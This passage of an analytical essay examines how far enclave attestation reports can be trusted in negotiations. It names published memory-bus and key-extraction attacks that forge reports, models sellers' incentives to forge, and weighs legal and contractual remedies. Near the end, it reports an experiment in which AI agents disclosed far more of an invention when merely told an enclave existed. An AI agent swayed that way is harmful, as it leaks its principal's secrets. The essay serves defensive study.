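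The organisation can revoke its certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects an attack, without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds reported for getting a signature from a TPM. The tests did not include an attempt to defeat the system.

AMD can give a cloud company its own signing key for SEV-SNP reports, called a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. AMD derives this key from a seed that it manages for that company, so a report signed with it points to the company as well as to AMD. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, which covers only SGX and TDX. Sakurai's design works with both vendors and lets any organisation take part, including a bank or a blockchain community.

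| Defence | New party to trust | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of cloud with a TPM | The cloud company and whoever makes the TPM | A server at the seller's premises posing as a cloud machine, if the link to the TPM is sound | Tampering by the cloud company's staff, or a flaw in the TPM |
| Shared list of approved processors | The members who inspect machines and vote | Forgery with a key from an unlisted processor | Tampering with a listed server after the inspection |
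| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs the certificate | Forgery with a key from a processor the organisation doesn't manage | Tampering by the organisation, or use of a key copied before it bought the processor |

The last entry in the table is a problem for second-hand servers. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine before use, for example with Intel's SGX Factory Reset. But a reset can't replace a copied Milan seed, so somebody elsewhere could sign reports as that processor even while it sat in a guarded building with a valid certificate.

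A buyer also needs a reliable way to learn which certificates and identifiers are legitimate. Participants in the IETF's discussions raised this question about processor identifiers, and Sakurai leaves the efficient distribution of certificates out of the paper. If the seller tells the buyer which organisation to trust, the seller can set up a company to certify its own premises. The buyer should instead choose the organisation and get the root certificate directly from it.

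Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also protects against relay attacks when the report contains the server's public key, because the private key can leak only through a physical attack, which the organisation's guards prevent. Sakurai sets aside bugs in the program, and Sardar and colleagues list other ways a key can leak without physical access. If the investor obtains the key in one of those ways, it can forward a report from an approved processor and pass the TEE Anchor check. An inventor therefore needs both a report tied to the finished connection and a machine tied to a trustworthy organisation.

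### Asking for reports from two vendors

A buyer might instead ask the seller to run the bid checker on both an Intel and an AMD server and provide a report from each. This helps most when the vendors' failures are independent. Fabricked exploited the routing rules in AMD's internal network, and ÆPIC Leak exploited the interrupt controller in Intel's processors. Neither attack would have produced the other vendor's report.

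The vendors also share weaknesses. Their current server enclaves all use deterministic encryption without freshness, and Chuang and colleagues attacked both Intel and AMD using memory-bus interposition. That attack alone would not forge both reports if the bid checker put its answer directly into the AMD report, but a later attack on the same weakness might.

Let $c$ be the chance that the seller has a method that defeats both vendors. If it doesn't, let $q$ be its chance of defeating each one separately. The chance that it can forge both reports is then

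$$c + (1-c)\,q^2.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the seller has a 10% chance of forging each vendor's report. With no shared method, it has a 1% chance of forging both. If $c$ is 5%, $q$ must be about 5.3% to keep each vendor's total at 10%, and the chance of forging both rises to about 5.3%. The second report then cuts the risk by roughly half, instead of the 90% the buyer might have expected.

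The formula still makes the buyer look safer than it is, because it treats the separate attacks as independent. A seller with the money and skill to defeat Intel is more likely than most to defeat AMD too. It could use an interposer to extract a PCK from its Intel server and software to extract a seed from an old Milan server. The two flaws are unrelated, but the same seller can exploit both, and its costs add rather than multiply. The buyer can make this harder by refusing Milan and asking for both checks on machines operated by different neutral companies.

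Two reports also don't help if the bid is fake or the checker has a bug, and a secret US government order could apply to both vendors.

Adding a second vendor can increase the inventor's risk, because if both enclaves receive the whole idea, the investor needs to break only one. Splitting the idea between them would avoid this, but it would bring back the slow computation on shares that *NDAI Agreements* discusses.

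## How the size of the stake changes the incentive to forge

Asking for reports from two vendors makes forgery more expensive, but a seller that expects to gain enough will still pay for it. A seller that could raise its price by only $50,000 has little reason to buy a server and hire somebody to attack it. If the same forgery could add $3 million, it may be a good investment. The buyer can make the same calculation, so it should believe the same valid report less as the stake grows.

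### A simple model of forgery

The following model is new and deliberately simple, although economists have studied each of its parts. Suppose many sellers tell their buyers about a rival bid, and a share $r$ of them are telling the truth. The truthful sellers run the bid checker and send a genuine report. The others can forge a report or send nothing, but sending nothing gives them away. If each of these liars forges with probability $f$, a buyer who receives a valid report should believe the claim with probability

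$$m = \frac{r}{r+(1-r)f}.$$

The buyer's credence is the probability that a seller whose report passes verification really has a rival bid. Suppose 30 out of 100 sellers have a rival bid and a fifth of the other 70 forge a report of one. Buyers then receive 30 genuine reports and 14 forged ones, and all 44 pass verification, so the credence is 30/44, or about 68%.

| Share of liars who forge ($f$) | Credence when $r$ is 0.3 ($m$) |
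|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

If all the liars forge, the reports are useless, because the buyer knew already that 30% of such claims are true.

The stake $S$ is what the seller gains if the buyer believes the claim completely. Assume that a half-convinced buyer raises its offer by half as much, so that a forger gains $mS$. The forger's expected cost is

$$K = A + dP,$$

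where $A$ is the outlay on the attack, $d$ the chance that somebody detects the forgery, and $P$ the penalty that follows. A liar forges if $mS$ is greater than $K$.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats all crime this way. A person commits an offence if it brings more, on average, than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker's offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Likewise, the liars in the model are ordinary sellers who happen to have no rival bid. But each forger also makes forgery less profitable for the others, because buyers who expect more forgeries pay less for any report.

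### Three ranges

If the stake $S$ is at most the forgery cost $K$, a forgery earns no more than it costs, even if the buyer fully believes it. Nobody forges, so the credence is 1.

If $S$ is somewhat larger than $K$, some liars must forge, because buyers would otherwise believe every report and forging would pay. As more liars join in, the credence falls, until forging only breaks even. At that point $mS = K$, so

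$$m = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad f = \frac{r\,(S-K)}{(1-r)\,K}.$$

The credence can't fall below $r$, which it reaches when $S = K/r$. At that stake and above, every liar forges, so the report carries no information.

With $r$ at 0.3 and a forging cost of $1 million, the model gives these results:

| Stake | Liars who forge | Credence | Honest seller's gain with a report | Gain if enclaves did not exist |
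|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | None | 1.00 | $0.5 million | $0.15 million |
| $1 million | None | 1.00 | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| $2 million | 43% | 0.50 | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| $3 million | 86% | 0.33 | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| $4 million | All | 0.30 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

When the stake is between $1 million and about $3.3 million, an honest seller's report is worth exactly $1 million to the seller, because buyers will pay no more for a report than it costs to fake one. The enclave helps most when the stake equals the $1 million forging cost, where it adds $0.7 million to what the seller would earn from an unverified claim. At a stake of $3 million, it adds only $0.1 million.

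The forgers don't profit in this middle range either, because equipment and expected penalties use up everything they take from buyers. Becker similarly argues that if thieves compete, the value of their time, capital and risk roughly equals what their victims lose.

In the first range, cheating is unprofitable. That range ends at the limit that Stephenson and colleagues calculated for cloud providers. Above that limit, a report loses its value gradually in the model.

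### The sale of the company

Suppose the buyer would offer $38 million if it were sure that no rival existed, and $41 million if sure that a rival had bid at least $40 million. The stake is the $3 million difference. If 30% of such claims are true, forging must cost more than $0.9 million for the report to raise the buyer's confidence in the claim above 30%, and at least $3 million for the buyer to believe it fully. If forging costs $1.5 million, the buyer would consider the claim 50% likely to be true and offer $39.5 million.

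The parts for a memory-bus attack cost less than $1,000, so nearly all of that $0.9 million has to come from other costs or the expected penalty. If the forger's outlay is negligible and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $9 million for the report to inform the buyer at all, and reach $30 million for the buyer to believe it fully. If the chance of detection is only 1%, those figures rise to $90 million and $300 million, both more than the company's value of about $40 million.

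In the model only the product $dP$ matters, so a rare but ruinous penalty deters as well as a frequent mild one when $dP$ is the same. A real seller can't lose more than it has, so raising the penalty from $90 million to $300 million would hardly affect the owners of this company. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the chance of punishment affects the number of offences more than changing its severity does. If they are right, the buyer should put more effort into making discovery likely than into writing a severe penalty clause.

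The results also depend on $r$, which the buyer can only estimate. If 60% of sellers who mention a rival bid really have one, forging must cost more than $1.8 million before the report makes the claim more credible. The threshold is this high because buyers already partly believe such claims, so a liar gains more by passing as honest.

### What the parts price leaves out

An attacker also needs a suitable server, somebody who can make the attack work, and time for failed attempts. Published designs and code reduce these costs but don't remove them. Suppose the whole project costs $300,000. That alone would make it unprofitable to forge any claim worth less than $300,000 to the seller, but larger deals would still depend on the penalty. In the company sale, the expense would offset a third of the $0.9 million, and at a 10% chance of detection the penalty would still have to exceed $6 million.

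Even this protection for small deals disappears if the forger can spread the outlay over many of them. *Security Highlight*, an article by the test-equipment maker Keysight, classes WireTap as a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack. The forger can use one stolen key in any number of negotiations, so a $300,000 outlay comes to $30,000 per negotiation after ten uses. A seller with $100,000 to gain would never spend $300,000 on an attack, but might well pay a broker $40,000 for a single forged report.

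Reuse also makes exposure more likely. If each forged report has an independent 10% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five reports and 65% for ten. What happens next depends on whether the victims compare their reports, since Intel's current certificates would show that all of them came from one processor. If one discovery exposes all $N$ forgeries, the expected cost of each is

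$$K_N = \frac{A}{N} + \big(1-(1-d)^N\big)P.$$

With an outlay of $300,000 and a penalty of $5 million for each exposed forgery, reuse can make forging much cheaper or much more expensive:

| Negotiations with the same key | Cost of each forgery if victims never compare reports | Cost of each forgery if one discovery exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |
| 5 | $0.56 million | $2.11 million |
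| 10 | $0.53 million | $3.29 million |

In the company sale, the report would be worthless in every row of the first column. In the second column, a buyer could fully believe a report if it knew that any forger would be using a key for the tenth time.

The buyer can't know this. Comparing reports doesn't deter a seller who steals a key from its own server and uses it once. A careful broker could also use a new processor for each client, which is practical if extracting the key needs only software, as on AMD's Milan chips. When the broker's clients pay the penalties, the broker has less reason than they do to protect their secrets. Every client has to trust a professional forger who could later blackmail them or name them to prosecutors. That should deter some sellers, although nobody has measured how many.

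### How a false claim comes to light

In Becker's model, society can catch more offenders by paying for more police and better equipment, but the buyer of the company can't catch a forger by paying for a better verifier, because a forged report passes every check. Evidence of the forgery has to come from outside the report, as when the supposed rival denies having bid, an employee talks, or the police find the broker's records.

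Buyers don't necessarily look for such evidence. The House of Lords case *Smith New Court Securities Ltd v. Scrimgeour Vickers (Asset Management) Ltd* (1996) involved invented rival bids. In July 1989 Citibank urgently wanted to sell 28 million shares in Ferranti, which it held as security for a defaulted loan. Its employee Mr Roberts told the share dealers Smith New Court that an Italian company, Aeritalia, had bid 81p a share and that a London broker had bid between 75p and 77p. Neither had bid. Smith paid slightly over 82p a share, about £23 million in total, but would have offered 78p without the lies.

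That September Ferranti disclosed that it had been the victim of a huge, unrelated fraud, and its shares collapsed. Smith then looked into how it had come to buy them, and discovered that Aeritalia had never bid. If Ferranti had been a healthy company, Smith might never have investigated, because a buyer who is pleased with a purchase has little reason to check on the bidder it beat.

The 10% chance of detection in the company sale is therefore a guess. The supposed rival bidder can at least deny having made a bid. Detection is probably less likely when an investor secretly keeps an inventor's idea, because no third party knows what the enclave was supposed to delete.

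But the report makes a suspicious buyer's case easier to prove. In the Ferranti litigation, Roberts said he had mentioned only "indications" from the other companies, not bids. The trial judge found that two of Smith's witnesses had lied about how they prepared their statements, and held that one of the three alleged misrepresentations was unproved because it rested on their evidence alone. The final judgment came more than seven years after the sale. A signed report of "at least $40 million" leaves no room for argument about who said what on the telephone. The buyer also doesn't have to show how the seller made the forgery, because a seller without a genuine bid can't produce a document that matches the report's fingerprint.

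A buyer can also raise the chance of detection by requiring in advance that the seller show the bid to an independent auditor after the sale. If that raised the chance to 50%, the necessary penalties would fall from $9 million and $30 million to $1.8 million and $6 million. The rival would have to agree to the audit, but it may care less about confidentiality once it has lost.

### What a court adds to the penalty

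Having to return the money does little to deter a seller from forging. A seller that keeps its gain if undetected and only repays it if caught comes out ahead on average, unless detection is certain or the seller's other costs are high.

The English courts faced this problem in the Ferranti case. The Court of Appeal awarded Smith £1,196,010, the difference between the price it paid and 78p a share. Smith's lawyers called this a "fraudster's charter". The House of Lords restored the trial judge's award of £10,764,005, which took account of the later collapse. It held that a fraudster must compensate for all loss flowing directly from the transaction, even loss nobody could have foreseen.

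The second award is almost exactly nine times the first. If the first is the stake and the chance of detection is again 10%, the second award gives a forging cost of 0.9 times the stake and a credence of 0.9. With the smaller award, the forging cost would be a tenth of the stake, and a report would carry no information if 30% of claims were true. The comparison is rough, because Citibank would have refused 78p and so didn't simply gain the difference. The larger award also depended on bad luck, since Smith's loss would have been small if the shares had held their value. The same lie therefore carries a heavier expected penalty when the asset sold is volatile than when it is stable.

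American law can also add to the penalty, depending on the wording of the contract. In *ABRY Partners* (2006), the Delaware courts held that a seller who lies about a fact in the contract can't rely on a clause that caps the buyer's damages. The buyer may seek full compensation or ask the court to undo the sale. But in 2026 the Delaware courts rejected a fraud claim about statements outside the contract, because the plaintiffs had signed a clause saying they had not relied on such statements. An attestation report sent during the talks could easily fall under such a clause.

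The result can be different without one. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which the court let a fraud claim over oral promises go ahead. It advises parties to put every significant representation in the written agreement. For the buyer of the company, this means having the seller warrant in the agreement that the rival bid existed, with the report attached.

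Damages tend to grow with the size of the deal, but the cost of an interposer doesn't. The credence in the middle range is $K/S$, so if the expected penalty doubles whenever the stake doubles, a larger stake need not make the report less believable. The risk grows when the stake rises and the penalty can't rise with it, for example because the seller is a shell company that will pay out the proceeds to its owners within a week.

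The person who decides to forge a report may not be the one who pays the damages. Roberts told the lies, but Smith recovered its damages from Citibank. An employee who would earn a bonus on the sale might forge a report even if the forgery is a bad gamble for the company. Roberts also faced a criminal trial, and fear of prison might lead another employee to refuse a gamble that favours the company.

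### When a bigger lie costs more

A forger with a stolen key spends no more to report a $60 million bid than a $40 million one. Most economic research on falsification instead assumes that a lie costs more the further it is from the truth, and this difference changes the results considerably.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, considers a sender who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher. The penalty for a small exaggeration is very small, so almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and subtracts the usual amount, so an honest sender would seem to have a lower number than he does. The receiver can still work out low numbers, because each sender who has one exaggerates by a predictable amount. Senders with numbers near 1 run out of room to exaggerate, so they all make the highest claims and the receiver can't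 tell them apart. Some of this pooling remains however large the penalty for lying is.

In the forging model, by contrast, reports are perfectly reliable whenever $S$ is at most $K$. A seller either has a rival bid or doesn't, and a signature can't be partly forged. Kartik's result fits the enclave's inputs better, because they can be exaggerated slightly. A friendly bidder who really offered $39 million might agree to write $40 million in the letter, and an uncompromised enclave would confirm that figure.

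In *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (1989), Lacker and Weinberg study contracts in which one side can falsify the result that determines payment. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify pays the same amount for all low results, then pays less than one additional dollar for each extra dollar of the result. Because the payment rises slowly, each small exaggeration earns less than it costs. This would help the buyer against a padded bid letter. But a forger with a stolen key will report whichever amount pays best, so the buyer has to limit the total gain from the claim.

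In *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), the examiner designs the test. In one example, a regulator approves cars, and the manufacturer can pay to make a car look cleaner than it is. When falsification is expensive, the regulator should set the test's standard above the legal one. The manufacturer will then pay to get a car that barely meets the law up to the higher standard, but for a car that breaks the law, closing the larger gap would cost more than approval is worth. In the example with the highest falsification cost, every decision is correct, even though the manufacturer falsifies the results of some clean cars.

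The buyer can't copy this by asking for proof of a $43 million bid instead of a $40 million one. Forging the higher bid would cost no more, and honest sellers with bids between the two amounts would be unable to provide the proof.

When falsification costs less, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the test should sometimes approve candidates who don't deserve it, so that they have less reason to cheat. This idea does apply to a stolen key. Suppose the bid checker always answers yes when there is a bid, and also answers yes 41% of the time when there isn't. A seller with no bid can forge a yes or run the real program and hope for one. In the company sale, where forging costs $0.9 million, both options are worth about $0.63 million, so a seller with no bid has no reason to forge. After a yes, the buyer's credence that there is a bid is 0.51. With an accurate checker it would be 0.30, because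 every seller with no bid would forge.

A seller who gets a no from a checker that gives false answers on purpose will want to run it again and claim the first run crashed, so the buyer would have to allow only one attempt. That limit is hard to enforce on a machine whose owner can restore old memory. Most buyers would also need some persuading to accept such a checker.

In this work's model, if falsification is free and secret, no test can give the receiver any information. If the receiver can observe how much the other side falsifies, the best test in a version of the model with two possible states preserves at least half the value of full information, even when falsification costs nothing. Enclave reports are closer to the first case.

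Splitting a large claim into smaller ones might reduce the incentive to forge. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer testing a worker on probation who can pay to fake good results. The need to deter faking limits how much the employer can learn at any moment, so reliable decisions take time. A buyer could likewise pay in stages and ask for a new report at each, keeping every stage's stake below the cost of forging. But this works only if each forgery brings a new cost. A seller who already has the key can forge again without spending more, so each stage would need its own risk of detection and its own penalty.

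### Honest sellers without an enclave

The basic model assumes that every honest seller can provide a report, so a seller without one must be lying. In reality a seller may have no suitable server, or the rival may forbid it to put the bid into any program. Suppose a share $e$ of the honest sellers can provide a report and the rest send nothing. The buyer's credence with a report is then $m$, and without one it is $n$:

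$$m = \frac{re}{re+(1-r)f}, \qquad n = \frac{r(1-e)}{r(1-e)+(1-r)(1-f)}.$$

A liar who sends no report now still gets some benefit of the doubt, so forging pays only if $(m-n)S$ is greater than $K$. In the company sale, suppose half the honest sellers lack an enclave and forging costs $0.9 million. About 20% of liars then forge, and the buyer's credence is 0.51 with a report and 0.21 without one. In the basic model, the same forging cost made the report uninformative. The report is informative here because the buyer no longer treats silence as proof of lying, so fewer liars forge.

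This hurts honest sellers without an enclave, who each gain about $0.64 million from a true claim, compared with $1.54 million for those with one. These honest sellers might be tempted to buy a forged report to support a real bid. That would not harm the buyer in that sale, but the seller's money would keep a forger in business.

Kartik discusses the extreme case in which nobody can lie but anyone can stay silent. When the conflict of interest is large, everyone discloses, because the receiver assumes the worst about silence. A buyer who assumed the worst about a missing attestation would punish sellers whose servers can't produce one, and would push more liars towards forgery.

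### Other weak points in the model

Some buyers may accept any report that verifies. If half of them do, a forger can expect full belief from that half and partial belief from the rest. In the company sale, forging must then cost more than $1.95 million, instead of $0.9 million, before careful buyers can learn anything from a report. AI agents could make this worse, since Bottazzi and Park found that language models disclosed much more when they were merely told in a prompt that an enclave was present.

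A buyer may also face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to raise its bid to a fixed figure. Suppose it will raise the bid only if its credence is at least 0.6. If every liar forged, no buyer would raise its bid and the forgers would lose money. In equilibrium, about 29% of liars forge, which keeps the credence at 0.6, and buyers raise their bids just often enough for forgers to break even. A larger stake then leaves the credence unchanged but makes buyers act on fewer of the reports they receive, which hurts honest sellers.

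The cost of forging also varies among liars. Suppose a fifth of them already have the equipment and could forge for $200,000, while the rest would need $5 million. The credence stays at 0.68 for every stake from about $0.3 million to $7.3 million, because only the equipped fifth forge in that range, and they always do. A buyer in such a market learns more by finding out which kind of seller it faces than by finding out the exact stake.

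Finally, some people dislike lying even when it pays. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran an experiment in which senders could use free messages, spend money to make themselves more credible, or do both. Senders preferred free messages, and those with high values began to spend money only as the conflict of interest grew. Of the theories they compared, Kartik's, in which lying itself reduces the sender's payoff, fitted the behaviour best. Such reluctance would raise $K$ for some sellers and make reports more reliable than financial incentives alone would. But an experiment can't show whether people would still be reluctant when a lie is worth $3 million, and a company can assign the forgery to the employee who minds lying least.

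## How much weight a counterparty should give an enclave-backed claim

A buyer rarely has the numbers required to use the forging model, especially the chance of detection. The buyer can still reach a sensible decision by asking five questions in order.

1. Who holds the machine? Flashbots separates the party that deploys the program, the party that runs the host software, and the party that owns the server and the building. The buyer should get a name for each. A seller who rents a whole server in somebody else's building can't easily fit an interposer, but may still control the host software.
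2. Which guarantee does the claim rest on? A statement of fact needs an authentic report at one moment. A promise to keep a secret needs memory that stays unreadable.
3. Can anyone check the claim after the deal? An auditor can open a bid letter and telephone the rival. Nobody can inspect the absence of a copy.
4. What is the stake? The claimant's possible gain determines how hard it will try to cheat, while the counterparty's possible loss determines how much risk it can accept. Flashbots mentions traders whose annual income depends on one specialised strategy. A leak could ruin them even if the thief earned little from it.
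5. Who pays if the report is false? The chip's vendor probably won't. In its notice about TEE.fail, AMD disclaims liability "of any kind" for the use of its products and refers to whatever agreement the customer has signed. The buyer has signed nothing with AMD about the seller's chip. Intel gives no warranties in its own notice and adds that no product can be absolutely secure.

If the first three answers are bad, a small stake is about the only good reason to rely on the report.

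### Four places to run the program

The weight depends on the claim as well as the place:

| Where the program runs | Seller's claim of a rival bid | Investor's promise to delete an idea |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own server | Little more than the seller's word, unless the stake is small | Almost none for a valuable idea |
| A named cloud, with evidence of location | Substantial, if the cloud company controls the host software | Moderate |
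| A neutral host that both sides accept | The most that a single report can earn | The most available, but less than for a fact that someone can check |
| Two vendors' enclaves | More than one report, mainly if different companies hold the machines | Less than one enclave, if each holds the whole idea |

A valid report from the seller's own server shows that the seller either has a bid or was willing and able to forge the report. A report from an EPYC Milan chip adds nothing to the seller's word, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to use software to copy the seed from which the chip's keys are derived. Intel's current servers are vulnerable to memory-bus attacks. A newer, fully patched AMD server is harder to judge. Researchers have forged reports from newer AMD servers, but they used flaws that AMD has fixed or is fixing, and nobody knows how many others remain.

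Such a report still stops a seller who would exaggerate on the telephone but wouldn't buy an interposer or hire a forger. It also commits the seller to one document. That may be enough for a claim that could change the price by $20,000. For the $3 million at stake in the company sale, the buyer should give the report no more weight than a written statement from the seller.

An inventor should give even less weight to an enclave-backed claim when the enclave runs on the investor's own server. The investor needs only one successful attack to get the whole idea, and that attack may leave no trace.

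If the seller proves that its machine is in a named cloud, the buyer should ask what the seller controls there. In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the cloud company runs the hypervisor, so the seller lacks the access needed for the memory-bus attacks and the software attacks on AMD. A seller who rents the whole server may control the hypervisor, which is enough to exploit an unpatched flaw like BreakFAST. Flashbots points out that Intel's ownership endorsements prove who owns a machine but not what software launched it.

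Cloud providers also differ in what they certify, as an engineer at Ritual explains in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Microsoft certifies that a virtual machine runs in Azure, but Intel's measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's system, so the buyer relies on Microsoft to vouch for both the location and the customer's system. Google publishes its firmware but doesn't certify the location, so the engineer could run that firmware in his basement and produce a report that looked exactly like one from a Google data centre. Flashbots has announced that its verification software supports "provenance checks" for Google Cloud, which should help with this.

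Evidence of a server's location can go out of date. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps its certified identity until the cloud company resets it, revokes the endorsement or lets the endorsement expire. Sakurai leaves attacks on the organisation's own machines out of scope and makes it responsible for its guards and suppliers. The buyer should check for revocation on the day of the report and accept some remaining risk from insiders.

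For the rival bid, that risk is probably small. KU Leuven names maintenance staff as one route to the hardware. But the engineer at Ritual expects an interposer attack in a large data centre to be "loud", because somebody has to get equipment past armed guards and biometric checks. The seller would also have to pay any accomplices out of its $3 million and trust them to keep quiet.

A neutral host has no interest in the outcome, and the counterparty helps to choose it. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for enclaves that inspect secret source code, recommends such a host for two reasons. A developer who hosted the enclave could forge its certificates, and a malicious host could steal the developer's code. The seller of the company also has a secret that a malicious host could steal. If it moves the enclave from its own server to a neutral host so that the buyer can trust the report, it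 has to trust the enclave to keep the rival's bid secret from that host.

Whether a host is neutral depends on the deal. A cloud company that sells AI products may be a fine host for the company sale and a poor one for an inventor with a new way to train AI models.

*Attestable Audit* could also help a buyer who isn't allowed to read the bid checker's code. One enclave runs agreed tests on the source and signs the results, and another certifies which compiled program came from that source. The buyer then learns, without seeing the code, that the program passed. The prototype only ran a syntax check and a security scan on a Python script, and those tests don't show that a bid checker handles yen and dollars correctly. The certificates are reusable, so the buyer should also check that the vendor hasn't since revoked the firmware version behind them. If it has, somebody must run the audit again.

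Asking for attestation reports from two vendors' enclaves helps less than choosing a neutral host, because one skilled team may be able to attack both servers if the servers are in the seller's office. With two neutral hosts, the seller would need accomplices in two companies.

Hacken's *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* recommends a different pair of signatures, in which Intel attests to the program and the cloud company attests to the machine. That pair is more useful to a buyer who worries about the seller's premises, because a second chip vendor can't vouch for the place where the machine is kept.

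### Why a leak is worse than a lie

A buyer who pays $3 million too much because of a forged report can recover the money if the forgery comes to light and the seller can still pay. An inventor can't recover an idea, because even if a court awards damages or forbids the investor to use it, the investor's engineers will still know that the approach works. The inventor may also be unable to prove a theft, since an investor that launches a similar product two years later can claim that its own staff had the same idea.

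The investor's promise also has to hold for as long as the idea is valuable, whereas the seller's lie only has to go undetected until the sale. An inventor should therefore discount an enclave-backed claim more heavily than the buyer of the company should, even if both face the same chance of an attack.

Claims about an agent's conduct can only be partly checked afterward. Suppose a bidding agent is meant to split any surplus equally. After the deal, both sides can reveal their private limits and run the program again on the same inputs. A different result would suggest tampering. This check works for programs with fixed rules, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A rerun also can't show whether the operator read the other side's price limit during the talks.

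### What a contract can restore, and at what cost

The simplest addition is a warranty, in which the seller promises in the sale agreement that a genuine bid of at least $40 million existed on a stated date. This covers more than the report does, because the seller is liable whether it forged the signature, invented the bid or gave the checker a friend's letter. An honest seller would also be liable if someone had fooled it with a fake letter, so it may ask for a higher price or narrower wording. The warranty protects the buyer only if the buyer can collect from the seller.

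A bond makes collecting easier. The buyer could pay $4 million of the price to an escrow agent, a third party who releases the money only when the seller meets agreed conditions. Here, an auditor would have to open the bid letter, match it to the fingerprint in the report and confirm it with the rival.

The audit matters more than the bond. If the bond is the forger's only cost and the chance of detection is 10%, as in the earlier calculation, the forger expects to lose $0.4 million, less than the $0.9 million needed to make the report informative to the buyer. If the audit raises the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss rises to $2 million, which raises the buyer's credence to two-thirds and its offer to $40 million.

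The seller's owners can't spend the $4 million bond while they wait. The contract also needs a rule for what happens if the rival refuses to talk, perhaps out of annoyance at losing the sale. If the seller forfeits the bond in that case, an honest seller may lose $4 million. If the seller keeps it, a forger can avoid losing the bond by naming a rival who never replies.

Bonds do little for an inventor, because the escrow agent needs an event to trigger payment and secret copying doesn't produce one. Staged disclosure is more useful. Suppose the $10 million invention from the earlier example divides into five parts that each add $2 million of value, and the investor pays for each part before its agent sees the next. Only one unpaid part is at risk at a time. Without those payments, an investor who had copied three parts would hold $6 million worth of the idea.

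Many inventions don't split so evenly. If the first four parts are useless without the fifth, almost the whole stake is in the last stage. The talks also take longer, and the investor has to pay for early parts before knowing whether the rest is any good.

A buyer can cap how much it will raise its offer because of a report. Suppose 30 of 100 sellers tell the truth, the stake is $3 million, and forging a report costs $1.5 million. In the earlier model, 30 of the 70 liars forge, and buyers pay all 60 sellers with a report an extra $1.5 million each. If buyers instead refuse to pay more than $1.49 million extra for any report, no liar can profit from forging, so buyers can believe every report. Honest sellers lose only $10,000 each, and buyers no longer pay the 30 forgers.

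Such a cap could work for a claim that raises the price gradually, such as one about the company's revenue. It works badly for a rival bid, because the buyer would know that the $40 million bid was real, offer $39.49 million and lose the company. The buyer also needs a good estimate of what a forgery would cost and the discipline to keep to the cap once a report has convinced it. For an inventor, a cap means keeping the most valuable secrets out of the enclave, which rules out some of the deals where an enclave would help most.

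### Vendors, researchers and builders

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for leaving physical security to the operator. Rob Stubbs, in a comment on Schneier's post, argues that a processor can hardly protect an entire system from physical attack, and that doing so would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a hardened device for storing keys. Enclaves still protect data from malicious software on the same machine. Customers who gave them up would have few alternatives, because Forough and colleagues estimate that computing on encrypted data or secret shares takes 100 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computing. Customers running a large language model without an enclave would often have to let the cloud company see everything.

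Attack researchers recommend safeguards for enclaves rather than abandoning them. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", and recommend location checks and lists of approved processors. Without these, a valid report could come from a machine in an attacker's possession. The Hacker News (2025) reports that software countermeasures are likely to be expensive.

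Companies that build services on enclaves say an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. Phala combines attestation with approved processors and verified data centres, and says it can revoke relocated hardware immediately. According to Hacken, the Oasis network considered itself unaffected by WireTap and Battering RAM. Oasis requires a vote to admit the operators who manage its keys, replaces transaction keys regularly and keeps a blacklist of processors. If a key lasts a day, someone who steals it can't use it to read years of messages. For many services with modest stakes, these defences are probably good enough.

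Several layers of protection justify more trust only if they fail independently. Hacken reports that Phala responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. TEE.fail defeated that combination within a month. After TEE.fail, Secret Labs said that neither data nor funds on Secret Network were at risk, even though Chuang and colleagues had used the attack to obtain the network's master key. By then Secret Network had stopped admitting unknown operators, so its assurance depended on the approved operators staying honest.

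All three groups would tell the buyer not to rely solely on a report from the seller's own server. They differ over how much an enclave adds once a reputable company holds the machine. A reader asked the engineer at Ritual whether he meant that enclaves don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He replied that those companies close the gap in physical custody today, but conceded that government orders remain a threat.

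Some of this disagreement can be tested. Cloud companies could let auditors count the employees who can read an ordinary virtual machine and those who could fit an interposer unnoticed. If the second number is far smaller, the enclave adds a lot of protection. The companies could also hire testers to try to fit an interposer in a working data centre. If the testers usually failed, the vendors' reliance on guards would look sound.

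Builders could plant invented trading plans in their enclaves and watch for trades that only a thief would make. This would miss a thief who waited for a more valuable plan, but it would be better evidence than the absence of known attacks. The vendors could settle much of the argument by making a server chip that encrypts memory differently at every write and detects old copies of data, if it ran fast enough for customers to use.

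### How AI agents read an attestation

An inventor's AI agent may also have to decide how much to trust an enclave. The ten models in the March 2026 experiment by Bottazzi and Park differed widely, which the averages obscure. Scores run from 0 for a reply that disclosed nothing about the invention to 1 for one that disclosed everything.

| Model | Told there is no enclave | Told there is an enclave | Told so, attestation passes | Told so, attestation fails |
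|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
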